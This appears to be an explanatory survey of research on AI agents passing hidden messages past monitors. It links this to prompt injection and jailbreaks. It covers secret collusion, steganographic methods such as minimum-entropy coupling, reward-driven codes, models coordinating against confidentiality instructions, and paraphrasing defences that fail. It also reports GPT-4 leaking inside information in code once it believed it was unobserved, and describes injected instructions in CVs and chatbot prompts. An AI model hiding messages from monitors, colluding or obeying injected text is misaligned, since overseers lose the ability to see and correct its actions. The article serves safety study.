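# Hidden messages between AI systems and their resemblance to jailbreaks

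## What hidden messages, jailbreaks and prompt injection are

A hidden message between AI systems is information that one language model passes to another inside text that looks ordinary to the people or programs overseeing them. The subject draws on two older ones. The first is steganography, the practice of concealing that a message exists, which has a long history in espionage and a shorter one in arms control. The second is the part of computer security that deals with jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are inputs that get a model to break its rules or obey someone it should not. The two overlap because language models now read a lot of text written by other language models, including web pages, emails, computer code and reports from models working on the same task. If a person can persuade a model to misbehave, another model may be able to do so too, perhaps in wording that no overseer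 would question.

### One stream of text

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one, then the one after that. Chatbots keep this design under the surface. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from a company that distributes open AI software, shows how with a toy example. A developer writes a standing instruction that the chatbot should talk like a pirate, and a user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The software joins the two into a single sequence. Marker tokens in front of each part show whether it comes from the system, the user or the assistant, and a last marker signals that the assistant's turn has come. The model then continues the sequence. (The answer, in dialect, is none.)

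Developers call the standing instruction a system prompt, and they call the labels roles. Outside material, such as a web page the model has fetched, enters the same sequence under a "tool" role. If the model reasons before it answers, its reasoning also enters the sequence, under a different role.

The roles are meant to determine whose instructions the model follows. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks fixed rules first, then OpenAI's system messages, developers' instructions, users' instructions, and default habits that context can override. Tool outputs, quoted text and the assistant's own earlier messages come last, with "No Authority". A model may use this material as information but should not follow instructions in it unless someone higher in the ranking has said to. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the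 Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not yet fully follow the document, partly because no training process can cover every situation.

The difficulty has a deeper cause than incomplete training. NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, traces many of the security weaknesses in language-model applications to the fact that data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. Older telephone exchanges had the same problem. They took control signals over the line that also carried voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) recounts that a new standard in the 1980s fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel.

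NIST likens prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack in which somebody types a database command into a form that expects, say, a name. Programmers can stop SQL injection completely by telling the database in advance which part of a query is data. Whether language models can have a similar fix is disputed. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against relying on the comparison in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, pointing out that a database processes commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. On this view, a model is an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can trick into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf, and no patch will fully fix it.

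*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides some direct evidence about what happens inside the model. The researchers put identical passages of ordinary web text under each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only how the labels affected the model. The researchers then applied it to a short conversation about gardening. It gave passages of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning under their correct label, 83% with all labels removed, and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as the user's. The result depended almost entirely on how the text sounded, with almost no effect from the label.

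That demonstration used one conversation and one fairly small open model, but Ye and colleagues found the pattern in others too. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% when the model's internal activity showed the least confusion about the source to 70% when it showed the most. In a separate test, the researchers reworded text that imitated a trusted source, keeping its argument but removing its style, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. In one of the team's tests, though, most models obeyed a plain injected instruction in 2% of attempts or fewer. Ye and colleagues suspect that models have learned to recognise familiar attacks, which would leave them exposed to unfamiliar ones.

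### Jailbreaks, injections and agents

A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse or its rules forbid. In one example from the *Model Spec*, a developer tells a library assistant that it may print any book in full. OpenAI's copyright rules override the developer's instructions, so when a user asks for the full text of a children's story, the assistant should decline and offer a summary. A user who talked it into printing the story anyway would have jailbroken it.

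In a direct prompt injection, the user types instructions meant to override the developer's. OpenAI gives the example of a sales chatbot with a catalogue of cars and prices. A customer tells it to disregard its instructions and sell a car for one dollar. The chatbot should refuse because the customer has no authority to set the price, not because selling a cheap car is dangerous or generally forbidden. A message can be both a prompt injection and a jailbreak. For example, NIST describes jailbreaks that work by overriding the system prompt.

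In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material that the model will process, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker needs no access to the chatbot. David C uses the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate has added a line to their CV telling the model to approve them for interview, in text that the model can read but the recruiter can't see. The main practical difference from a jailbreak is that the user has done nothing wrong and is often the one harmed. "Prompt injection" on its own generally means this indirect kind.

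Prompt injection is more dangerous when the model can act. An agent is a language model that uses tools and takes several steps towards a goal. It writes a command, a program runs it, the result goes back into the model's stream of text, and the cycle repeats. An injection that would only make a chatbot give a bad answer can make an agent with access to email send that answer to someone.

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that exchange messages, either because a developer has divided a job among them or because they meet in a shared space. One model's output becomes another's input, and it is not obvious how much authority that input should have. If it arrives as a tool result, it has no authority under OpenAI's scheme. But the *Model Spec* also describes the user role as a "catch-all" for data that a developer wants to supply, so a developer may well deliver a second agent's message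 under the user's label. Whether the message counts as information or as an instruction would then depend on how the developer built the system.

### The prisoners' problem

So far the attacker's text has been in plain language, even where a person could not see it. Steganography hides a message, called the payload, inside ordinary-looking content so that an observer does not know it is there. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) traces the practice back to Herodotus, who describes a warning that reached the Greeks hidden under the wax of a writing tablet.

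The modern theory of hidden messages starts from a puzzle that Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories posed in 1983. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden reads every letter and will end the correspondence if he finds anything secret. So each letter must look innocent to the warden and carry a second meaning for the other prisoner. Researchers usually assume that the warden knows what methods of concealment exist and lacks only a key that the prisoners agreed on beforehand.

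According to Anderson and Petitcolas, Simmons used the prison as a cover story because he wanted academics to think about a problem that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union were considering placing sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. Each sensor was to report how many missiles there were without revealing where they were, and each side had to be sure that the other's equipment was not secretly sending the location along with the count.

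Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains how such smuggling can work even when the warden decodes everything. Suppose the warden holds a key that unlocks every message and believes the sender has only one key for locking them. The sender actually has two, and each turns the same message into a different scrambled version. Both versions unlock to the same plain text, so the warden finds what he expected and lets the message through. The receiver checks which key the sender used, and reads one as 0 and the other as 1. The hidden information is carried by the choice of key and doesn't appear in the plain text.

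In Simmons's first scheme, a message carries *m* bits of open content and *r* bits that prove it is genuine. The sender can use ℓ of those *r* bits, but not all of them, for secret content. The open content stays intact, but only *r* − ℓ bits are left to prove the message is genuine. Ordinary language leaves similar room for secret content, because there are many ways to say the same thing and readers seldom ask why the writer picked one of them.

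Anderson and Petitcolas distinguish a passive opponent, such as a warden who only reads messages, from an active one, who alters them. They recall a wartime postal censor who changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased". The change kept the meaning but broke the code hidden in the wording, and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?"

The puzzle applies fairly well to AI. The talk *Secret Collusion Among Generative AI Agents* recasts the prisoners as AI agents that share a task and the warden as an overseer who reads their conversation to keep them from misbehaving. One prisoner is the sender, the model that writes a message, and the other is the receiver, the model that reads it. The warden is the monitor, a person or program that reads messages between models and can block them. A covert channel is any route that carries information nobody meant or permitted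 it to carry, and steganography in text is one way to create one.

Three neighbouring practices are easy to confuse with it:

- Encryption conceals what a message says and leaves the fact of secrecy in plain view. Scrambled text does not look like language, so a prisoner who sent it would go straight to solitary confinement. Anderson and Petitcolas mention a British police force that found encrypting its radio was not enough, because criminals reacted to the mere presence of encrypted traffic nearby.
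- Slang and shorthand may shut an outsider out, but the outsider can tell, and can ask or learn. Two agents that abbreviate heavily to save space are hard to follow without being steganographers. They become so when their words also have an innocent reading that they count on the monitor to accept.
- Watermarking puts a mark in content to show where it came from. Developers can watermark a model's output so that others can later tell that a machine wrote it. Everyone may know that the marks are in use, and an opponent wins by destroying the mark. Against steganography, an opponent wins merely by noticing.

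### Two questions about every message

The prisoners both want to escape and both know the code, but a model that reads another model's text may share neither a plan nor a code with it and still behave differently afterwards. Every case therefore requires separate answers to two questions: whether the message is hidden from the monitor, and whether the receiver cooperates or is influenced without knowing it.

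A cooperating receiver tries to decode the hidden message and act on it. An unwitting receiver changes its behaviour because of a message it was not trying to decode. A plain-language message needs no decoding, so the distinction then depends on whether the receiver recognises the message as a proposal and accepts it, or mistakes it for something else, such as an order from its user.

| | Cooperating receiver | Unwitting receiver |
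|---|---|---|
| **Hidden from the monitor** | Two models share a code and use it to coordinate | Harmless-looking wording shifts the receiver's answers |
| **Open to the monitor** | Agents agree in plain language to break a rule | A web page carries an instruction that an agent takes for its user's |

These problems differ in what goes wrong and in what a monitor can do about it. When two models share a code, both are untrustworthy, and the monitor has to find or garble the code. When harmless-looking wording steers the receiver, the receiver may be well behaved and there may be no code to find, since the text can work without containing a second message that anyone could read out. When agents plot in plain language, any competent monitor could catch them if it reads the messages in time and has the power to stop them. An injected web page works because the receiver loses track of who is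 speaking, so a better monitor can reduce the problem but not remove its cause.

The borders between these categories are not perfectly sharp. "Hidden" means hidden from a particular monitor. A recruiter looking at the page won't see the invisible line in the CV, but a program that extracts all the text will pick it up. Cooperation also comes in degrees. If one agent argues another into a bad plan, the second agent did not start out willing, but by the end it knows what it is doing.

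Getting a hidden message to another model also achieves less than steering that model into harm. Suppose a sender smuggles the words "approve this invoice" past a monitor, and the receiver decodes them correctly. Whether the receiver approves a fraudulent invoice still depends on its training, its rules and how much authority it gives the sender, just as if the request had been made openly. If it would refuse, the sender also needs a jailbreak. If it was already willing, the message only signalled when to act. To show steering, an experiment has to compare the same receiver's behavior with and without the message and find that the message led it to do something harmful.

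Sometimes, though, the transfer itself is the harm. A sensor that secretly transmitted a missile's position would cause harm once the other side read the message, as would an agent that secretly sent a patient's records to an outsider.

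## Two models that share a secret code

Simmons's prisoners agree on a code before they start writing to each other, and each wants to read the other's hidden messages. Two language models can be in the same position. Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) gave the first formal account of this case in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*. In secret collusion, agents coordinate in ways that break their system's rules and hide this coordination in messages that look innocent. The receiver is willing from the start, so the hard part is getting past the monitor.

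### Why two agents would collude

Motwani and colleagues consider a group of agents that communicate over shared channels while a monitor watches every channel. Like the prisoners' warden, the monitor may be able only to read messages or also to alter them, and a stronger monitor can inspect or alter the agents themselves. The agents may encrypt their messages only if the monitor can decrypt them. Two agents that want to hide information therefore have to disguise it in messages the monitor can read.

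The argument for why they would bother is short. Suppose an agent's objective, *J*, is the sum of a main goal, *g*, such as the return on an investment portfolio, and some conditions, *h*, such as not committing fraud. Collusion raises *g* whether or not anyone notices it, and getting caught lowers *h*:

- *g*(secret) = *g*(open) > *g*(honest)
- *h*(secret) = *h*(honest) > *h*(open)

Secret collusion matches the best available value on both lines, so it has the highest *J*. Training agents towards a higher *J* therefore pushes them towards secret collusion if they are capable of it, even without any wish to deceive anyone.

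In 2024, language models were mostly unable to communicate in a secret code. Motwani and colleagues tested six models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on the separate skills this requires. GPT-4 could encode and decode text in a common computer format 92% of the time, but it managed a simple letter-shifting cipher only 54% of the time. It could carry out modern encryption only with a tool that runs code. In a group test with an overseer reading along, a GPT-4 sender and receiver coordinated without detection in about 26% of attempts. The researchers concluded that monitoring and ordinary security measures would probably contain the models of the day. They also found that the skills grew with model size, sometimes in sudden jumps, and that colluding models might gain on an overseer of equal ability.

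In their best-known example, a human user asked GPT-4, acting as an assistant, for investment advice about particular companies. The system prompt contained inside information and several instructions not to share it, and the model had been told that an overseer was reading its output. GPT-4 refused to give the advice unless it and the user shared some knowledge that could serve as a codebook and that the overseer apparently lacked. In that case, it passed on the inside information in code. If the user suggested a safe topic, such as the weather, the coded text could look like ordinary conversation.

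This is an unusual jailbreak because the user did not need to argue that sharing the information was acceptable. According to Motwani and colleagues, the model shared it once it believed it could do so undetected, which suggests that it had been following the rule only where somebody could check. The evidence is a qualitative case study of a model several generations old. It also covers only the sender, since the receiver was a human who wanted the information all along.

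### When the reward favours a code

The user in that example set up the conditions for a code. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Mathew, Matthews and colleagues (2025) asked whether rewarding the wrong thing in training could produce a code that nobody intended.

Suppose a company uses one model to summarise job applications and another to choose whom to interview. The company rewards the pair for matching its past decisions, which favoured men, and penalises the first model whenever an overseer notices that a summary reveals the applicant's sex. An honest pair loses some of the reward because the past decisions were biased. A pair that mentions sex openly incurs the penalty. A pair scores highest if its summaries convey the applicant's sex in a way that the second model picks up and the overseer misses. These incentives satisfy the inequality from Motwani and colleagues, though the company may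 not realise it has created them.

Mathew and colleagues used two methods to put models under this kind of pressure. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a model's parameters after each attempt so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In-context reinforcement learning leaves the parameters unchanged and lets the model improve from feedback in its prompt. The researchers report the first demonstration that a badly specified reward can lead language models into unintended steganographic collusion.

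Accounts differ on how sophisticated the resulting codes were. Mathew and colleagues call the steganography that their methods elicit "sophisticated", while *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the same work as showing that "simple forms" of hidden communication can emerge. Mathew and colleagues designed their methods to bring out such codes, so the experiment shows that reward pressure can produce a code, but not how often it does so in commercial training, where developers are not looking for one.

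Mathew and colleagues then tried two standard countermeasures, having a monitor read the messages and paraphrasing them before delivery, but neither was fully effective. Motwani and colleagues had already given a theoretical reason why paraphrasing might not be enough. Paraphrasing keeps a message's meaning, so the sender can still hide information in what it chooses to say. If the summariser in the hiring example mentions hobbies only for men, a careful paraphrase will preserve that difference. They showed in a theorem that even under ideal paraphrasing, the hidden channel can carry up to as much information as there is uncertainty about the message's meaning. A monitor could alter the meaning too, but then the agents may no longer be able to do their job.

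### How well a message can hide

So far "hidden" has meant that a particular overseer failed to notice. In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed a stricter measure, which does not depend on how clever the overseer is. It compares two probability distributions, one over the texts a sender would write normally and one over the texts it writes when they carry a payload. If *P*(*x*) is the probability of a text *x* in normal use and *Q*(*x*) its probability with a payload, the distance between them is the relative entropy:

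*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) log₂ [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)]

The sum runs over all possible texts. When *D* is zero, the distributions are identical, so reading the text cannot improve any monitor's guess. The larger *D* is, the more evidence each message provides.

Suppose a sender can phrase each sentence in two ways and uses each bit of an encrypted payload to choose between them. Encrypted bits look random, so the sender uses each wording about half the time. If people normally use the two wordings equally often, *D* is zero. If they normally choose the first wording nine times out of ten, *D* rises to about 0.53 bits per sentence, or 53 bits over 100 sentences. A monitor could notice this simply by counting, because the rarer wording would appear about fifty times in those 100 sentences instead of the expected ten.

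Minimum-entropy coupling brings the distance back to zero when the wordings have unequal probabilities. A coupling is a rule for making two random choices together while keeping the original probabilities of each. Here the two choices are the encrypted payload and the text. Many couplings meet this condition, including the useless one in which the two are independent. The sender wants the coupling with the least joint entropy, meaning the least randomness in the pair as a whole, because its text reveals the most about the payload. A monitor sees only the text, whose probabilities have not changed, so *D* is zero. The receiver has the key and knows the rule, so it can work backwards from the text to the payload.

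Scientific American's *AI Could Smuggle Secret Messages in Memes* reported the result as the first algorithm to hide messages in realistic text, images or audio with perfect security. The guarantee is that the text looks exactly like the normal output of a known source. This works well when the source is a language model whose probabilities the sender can read, and less well when a monitor has its own idea of what normal writing looks like. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (Norelli and Bronstein, 2025) notes that formal models of steganography assume somebody can say exactly how plausible every possible text is. Generative AI has made that assumption more realistic, but it still isn't true. The method also protects only against monitors that are limited to reading the text. A monitor that can see the sender's computation, like the stronger monitors that Motwani and colleagues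 describe, may detect it. GPT-4 was far from able to use the method unaided, since it could solve only the smallest version of the coupling problem, with two options on each side.

### How much fits

Even a perfectly secret code can fit only a limited message in a text. If 100 sentences each have two equally likely wordings, each choice carries one bit, so the text can carry 100 bits. At eight bits per character, that is enough for about 12 characters, such as "sell at noon". If people use one wording nine times out of ten and the other one time out of ten, a perfectly hidden message gets at most 0.47 bits from each sentence, and the 100 sentences hold fewer than six characters.

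A channel that carries one bit per sentence is enough for two models that have already made plans. One bit can choose between two plans, and ten bits can pick one order from a list of 1,024. Without plans, the sender would have to spell out its message, and a 600-character paragraph of reasons would take 4,800 sentences. The sender can therefore tell a willing partner when to act, but can hardly persuade an unwilling one.

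Other schemes can hide far more text, because real writers choose among many words at every step and because English is predictable enough to compress. Norelli and Bronstein showed that two parties with the same language model and a secret key can hide one text inside another with the same number of tokens. In one of their examples, a passage praising Julius Caesar conceals an attack on him. Open models with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, were enough. A laptop could encode or decode a message the length of a paper's abstract in seconds, and a message that long could hold an argument. Norelli and Bronstein imagine a company whose public chatbot gives well-behaved answers that hide an unrestricted model's answers, which customers with the key can read.

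The extra room reduces secrecy somewhat. Norelli and Bronstein compared their fake texts with 1,000 real posts and comments from Reddit, an online forum, using a language model to estimate how probable each one was. The fakes fell within the range of the real posts, but they were usually less probable than the texts hidden inside them. The method occasionally forces an odd word where the context allows only one natural continuation, so Cachin's distance is above zero. Human readers may well miss these words, but a monitor that calculates probabilities could use them as evidence of a hidden message.

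### What newer models can do

Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4. Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that agents with ordinary tools can now build mathematically secure hidden channels, and that the main obstacle is now agreeing on the details.

Without such tools, results vary from model to model, and the usual scoring method doesn't show why. Researchers have generally checked only whether the receiver recovered the message. In Zolkowski and colleagues' message-passing test (2025), for example, a transmission fails if the receiver cannot reconstruct the message. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* that either model could have caused such a failure, because the sender may have hidden nothing or the receiver may have missed what was hidden.

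They therefore scored hiding and decoding separately. Three smaller commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote 7,200 replies to everyday requests, such as one for travel advice. Each reply was supposed to answer the request and hide a private message according to a stated rule. Each model then tried to decode its own replies using the same rule, while a separate program checked whether the message was recoverable from the text. In 168 cases, the message was recoverable but the model failed to decode it.

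In 706 replies, the program also recovered the message from patterns of word length or first letters that the rules had not specified. Gemini wrote 675 of these replies. The matches are unlikely to be coincidence, because the same checks found none in 1,500 texts paired with unrelated messages. But Tailor and colleagues note that a recoverable message does not prove that the model meant to encode it that way.

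Other models could barely read these texts. The researchers gave all three decoders the same 158 replies that carried a message in one of the unrequested patterns. Gemini, which had written nearly all of them, recovered 157 of the messages, while GPT-5.4 mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku one. A monitor built on a different model might do just as badly, even if it knew the stated rule. But the gap arose partly because the other models didn't know where to look. On a mixed set of 72 such texts, an explanation of how to extract the hidden symbols raised Claude Haiku's score from 5 to 57 and GPT-5.4 mini's from 16 to 30.

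A correct decoding doesn't necessarily mean that Gemini read every character. Tailor and colleagues took texts that Gemini had decoded correctly and changed the hidden message by a single character. Gemini returned the original message in 44 of 58 cases and the altered one in only four. When they replaced the whole message, it returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. So Gemini does read the code, but it probably also corrects what looks like a spelling mistake. This is harmless if the message is a common word, but it would ruin a password or an account number, where every character matters and none is predictable.

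### Blackjack and night skies

Rose and colleagues, a team centred on Oxford, tested a case in which the hidden message changes what the receiver does. They had language models play blackjack, a card game in which the odds shift as cards leave the deck. One agent counts the cards and, when the remaining deck favours the player, tips off a teammate through ordinary table talk. The teammate then raises its bets. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* explains that the two agents invent a new code before each game, so a monitor can't just learn one code and watch for it. The message fits easily into small talk because the teammate mainly needs to know whether the odds are good or bad.

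Language models that monitored the conversation could not tell colluding games from honest ones unless they had seen examples of the type of code in use. Carissa Cullen, who co-leads the project, told Oxford Engineering that Claude Sonnet 5 marked every game as collusion when told to look for suspicious behaviour. When given examples from the committee discussions that the team had used to develop its own detector, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 colluding games.

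The team's detector used the activity inside the models rather than what the players said. It consisted of simple classifiers trained on the committee discussions to recognize collusion from that activity. On each of four open models, the best version ranked colluding games above honest ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 to 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, even though the collusion was hidden from anyone reading the conversation. However, the researchers had instructed the pair to collude. The detectors worked only partly on collusion that had arisen without instructions in environments built by other teams. Models told to collude may differ internally from models that start colluding without being told.

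Images can hide longer messages than small talk can. Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues (2026), in *How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?*, asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to draw 50 ordinary-looking images, each hiding a short message they supplied, and let the model choose the method. Fable tended to use small variations in ordinary scenery, most often a city skyline at night. One lakeside scene held a 40-character sentence, more than three times what the 100 sentences above could hold.

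The researchers then showed each finished image to a new Fable session that had no access to the drawing code and no prearranged scheme. *Anthropic's AI Hid a Secret Message in the Stars* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Fable recovered 39 of the 50 messages and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recovered 44. With only 50 images, the difference could easily be chance. Both models had instructions to look for a message and could use programming tools to analyse the picture.

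A message that a stranger can read without a key can also be read by any monitor that looks for it, so this result doesn't show that frontier models can hide messages from every monitor. By the standards of the prisoners' problem this is weak steganography, because the warden can read the message without any secret shared between the prisoners. The message is hidden only as long as nobody thinks to check a picture of a lake, though that may be some protection in practice. Dellinger mentions a user on X who had to give both models quite leading prompts before they found the message in the researchers' own example. In the blackjack game, by contrast, the monitor was looking hard but did not know the code.

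### What the receiver brought to it

The blackjack teammate is the clearest case in these studies of one model's hidden message changing another's behaviour. It bets more when it receives the signal, which it would not otherwise have known to do. But the researchers had told it to collude before the game began, so it was already willing to cooperate and used the signal only to time its bets. The receivers that Mathew and colleagues studied took part because training rewarded them for it. The decoders in the text and image tests only had to report what they found.

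None of these experiments sent the receiver a hidden request that it would have refused if made openly, so they can't show that concealment helps one model overcome another's training or rules. The only safeguard that clearly failed was the sender's, when GPT-4 disclosed inside information to a user who wanted it.

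## Two models that work out a code while they cooperate

The blackjack players in those studies agreed on a code before each game, and the models that Mathew and colleagues studied developed theirs under pressure from a reward. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two models that had never interacted could form a code just by working together. The models' parameters stayed fixed, they had no codebook and no chance to negotiate one, and the sender had instructions not to reveal its secret. Several pairs still learned to communicate the secret, so a monitor that only keeps models from discussing a code may not stop them from forming one.

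The researchers give the example of two agents coordinating a military evacuation. One has classified intelligence about enemy positions. The other plans the routes but isn't cleared to see that intelligence. Both succeed if everyone gets home, so a hint from the first agent would help them, but it could also expose the source of the intelligence.

### Four sentences and a secret

In the simplest version of the experiment, both models saw the same short report of a routine site inspection. The sender also saw one of four possible private values and chose one of four ready-made summaries of the report. All the summaries were accurate and none mentioned the value. The receiver read the chosen summary and guessed the value, and then both models learned only whether the guess was right. A wrong guess did not reveal the value to the receiver, and the sender never saw the guess. Each model kept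 a record of its own past rounds and reread it before each new round.

There are 24 ways to pair four values with four sentences, and any of them allows perfect communication if both models use it. Suppose the sender happens to choose the second sentence for value 3, and the receiver guesses 3. Both record a success. The next time the value is 3, the sender has a reason to choose that sentence again, and the receiver has a reason to guess 3 when it sees it. After enough successful rounds, the two records work as a codebook, even though neither model proposed one.

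Dineen and colleagues ran 15 games of 24 rounds for each of nine pairings of models. In six pairings, the receiver was identifying the value more often than chance by the end. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy, 95%, compared with 25% for guessing. As the receiver, Sol could also identify the value well above chance from the choices of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, but when they swapped roles, Sonnet made the same guess on every final check.

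To find out how much the feedback contributed, the researchers took 20 Sol games that had reached 54% accuracy after eight rounds and continued each one both with and without feedback. Over the next 16 rounds, accuracy rose to 87.5% with feedback but only to 58% without it, even though the pairs kept exchanging messages.

### Accuracy and its ceiling

Like Tailor and colleagues, Dineen and colleagues separate the sender's failures from the receiver's. They use two measures. The first, *J*, is the probability that the receiver correctly guesses a new secret chosen at random, given what both models have experienced so far. (It is unrelated to the *J* that stood for an agent's objective earlier.) If there are *K* equally likely secrets, the sender picks message *m* for secret *s* with probability *q*(*m* | *s*), and the receiver answers *s* to message *m* with probability *r*(*s* | *m*), then

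*J* = (1/*K*) Σₛ Σₘ *q*(*m* | *s*) *r*(*s* | *m*)

The second measure, *V*, is the accuracy of an ideal receiver that knows the sender's habits exactly. For each message, it guesses whichever secret makes that message most likely:

*V* = (1/*K*) Σₘ maxₛ *q*(*m* | *s*)

Suppose the sender uses one sentence for secrets 0 and 1, a second for 2 and a third for 3. An ideal receiver always gets 2 and 3 right and gets the other two right half the time, so *V* is 75%. A receiver that answers 0 to everything has a *J* of 25%. *J* can never exceed *V*, because no guessing strategy beats always choosing the most likely secret for each sentence.

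Some messages gave the secret away before the receiver had learned to read them, which matters for confidentiality. The researchers used the true secrets and the sender's choices at the end of each game to work out what each sentence had come to mean. When they used this key to decode test messages from round four, it was about 10 percentage points more accurate than the receiver had been at the time, though with a wide margin of error. It is an open question whether an agent could later do the same from its own records, without the true secrets.

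Some pairs also partly agree on a code from the start. In separate games that openly allowed signalling, Sol senders and receivers independently ranked four weather sentences in the same order, from clear skies to thunderstorm. When the sender used that order, a new receiver identified every value without practice. When the researchers reassigned the sentences to conflict with that order, the receiver got every value wrong at first and needed about eight rounds of feedback to recover. The inspection sentences gave less of a head start, and receivers began at about chance when the researchers fixed the sender's code for them.

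### Passing a secret through security updates

Choosing messages from a menu is very different from ordinary work, so Dineen and colleagues built a second game in which the sender writes its own. The sender is a security company's agent that knows which of four network connections is malicious. A customer's agent must block one connection, and the team scores a point if it blocks the malicious one. Each round, the sender writes a one-sentence summary of a public report. The report stays the same and contains no information about which connection is malicious. The sender's instructions are to keep its finding confidential and to include only what the report supports. It is therefore rewarded for an outcome that depends on information it must not share.

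A third model, the monitor, compares each summary with the report and should block anything that discloses the finding, looks like a code or adds unsupported claims. It cannot see the finding or any earlier message. Sol was the receiver and the monitor in every game, while five models played the sender for ten games of 60 rounds each. At the end, the researchers tested each pair on 16 new cases.

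| Sender | Final accuracy | Without the receiver's history | Final updates delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 26.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 26.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 20.6% | 94.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 30.6% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 30.0% | 80% |

Sol and Terra formed a working channel in all ten of their games. Opus did so in three, and in one of those its code was so easy to recognise that a receiver with no history still got 13 of 16 cases right. Sonnet scored far below chance because the checks rejected nearly all its final updates, and a rejected update counted as a failure.

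Dineen and colleagues suggest that some models may have crossed a threshold of capability, but the scores aren't enough to tell whether they have. Luna's updates usually got through but gave the receiver no useful information, either because Luna could not form a code or because it followed the confidentiality instruction. Sonnet's result doesn't show what the receiver would have learned from the updates it never saw.

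### What the receiver was reading

The researchers changed one thing at a time in the Sol games to test whether the updates carried the secret, since high accuracy alone does not prove that they did. Accuracy fell to 27.5% when each final update was replaced with the same standard reply, and to 26.2% when the original updates were kept but the receiver's history was removed. When the receiver was given an update that the sender had written for a different connection, it blocked that different connection in all 160 decisions.

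The receiver followed the swapped update to the wrong connection every time, which is strong evidence that the wording controlled its choice. The swap would have made little difference if the receiver had been relying on the public report or on some pattern in past answers. The history test showed that the wording meant nothing special to a newcomer. A short memory was enough, though, as the receiver still got 95.6% of the original cases right with only its latest eight rounds.

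The differences in wording could be tiny. In the first Sol game, for example, the updates for two of the findings said almost the same thing about the same investigation team. A person reading one of them would have no reason to suspect a code.

The monitor let some suspicious updates through. Among the 320 final updates from Sol and Terra, four contained a simple spelled-out clue to the malicious connection. Another 42, all from Sol, claimed that someone was already reviewing or investigating the logs, when the report said only that the logs were available. The monitor was therefore not the perfect one that Dineen and colleagues imagine in their introduction. To check whether these lapses explained the result, they removed every update with a spelled-out clue or an added claim, which left 228. The receiver identified the finding in 220 of these with its history and in 63 without it, so the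 channel did not depend on the monitor's obvious mistakes.

### Rewriting the updates

The researchers also tried paraphrasing. Another copy of Sol rewrote each update before delivery, using only the update and the public report.

They first rewrote the final updates from the ten finished Sol games. Correct decisions fell from 158 out of 160 (98.8%) to 72 (45%), still well above the 25% expected from guessing. In 45 of the 160 rewrites, the paraphraser described logs that were available or awaiting review as under active review, so part of the drop could have come from changes in meaning. The researchers found 28 cases in which the original update stuck to the report and the rewrite kept its facts. The receiver was right in all 28 before the rewriting but in only 12 afterward, which suggests that new wording alone is disruptive.

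In the second test, the rewriting began in the first round. The sender's history kept its original messages, the receiver saw only the rewritten versions, and neither was told about the paraphraser. Three new pairs learned more slowly than matched pairs without rewriting, but after 60 rounds they reached 75%, 87.5% and 87.5%, while each matched pair reached 100%. The receiver did much worse in all three rewritten games when its history was removed, so it had learned to read the paraphraser's output.

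A plausible explanation is that the paraphraser reworded messages consistently enough for the models to build a code around its changes. The sender could see which connection the receiver blocked, and could keep using whatever phrasing led to success, even if the receiver never saw that phrasing. Some of the information may also have travelled in the meaning of the messages, which Motwani and colleagues had shown is possible even with an ideal paraphraser. The three rewritten games contained 74 cases of the same factual error about the logs, and an error that follows one kind of update more often than another can carry information. The original and the rewrite stated the same supported facts in only ten of the 48 final checks. The receiver got nine of those right, but ten cases are too few to show how well the channel works when the paraphraser makes no errors.

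Paraphrasing looks like a much weaker defence after both tests than after the first alone. A defence can break a code that two agents learned before it was in place and still fail against agents that have had time to adapt to it.

### How far the result reaches

Ten games per sender is a small sample, and only three pairs learned under paraphrasing. Each round's secret was one choice among four, or two bits, so even a channel that worked perfectly from the first round would have carried only 120 bits over a 60-round game, enough for about 15 characters. Both models also had the four possible answers in advance. These results don't show that a pair could develop a code for passwords, reasons or instructions.

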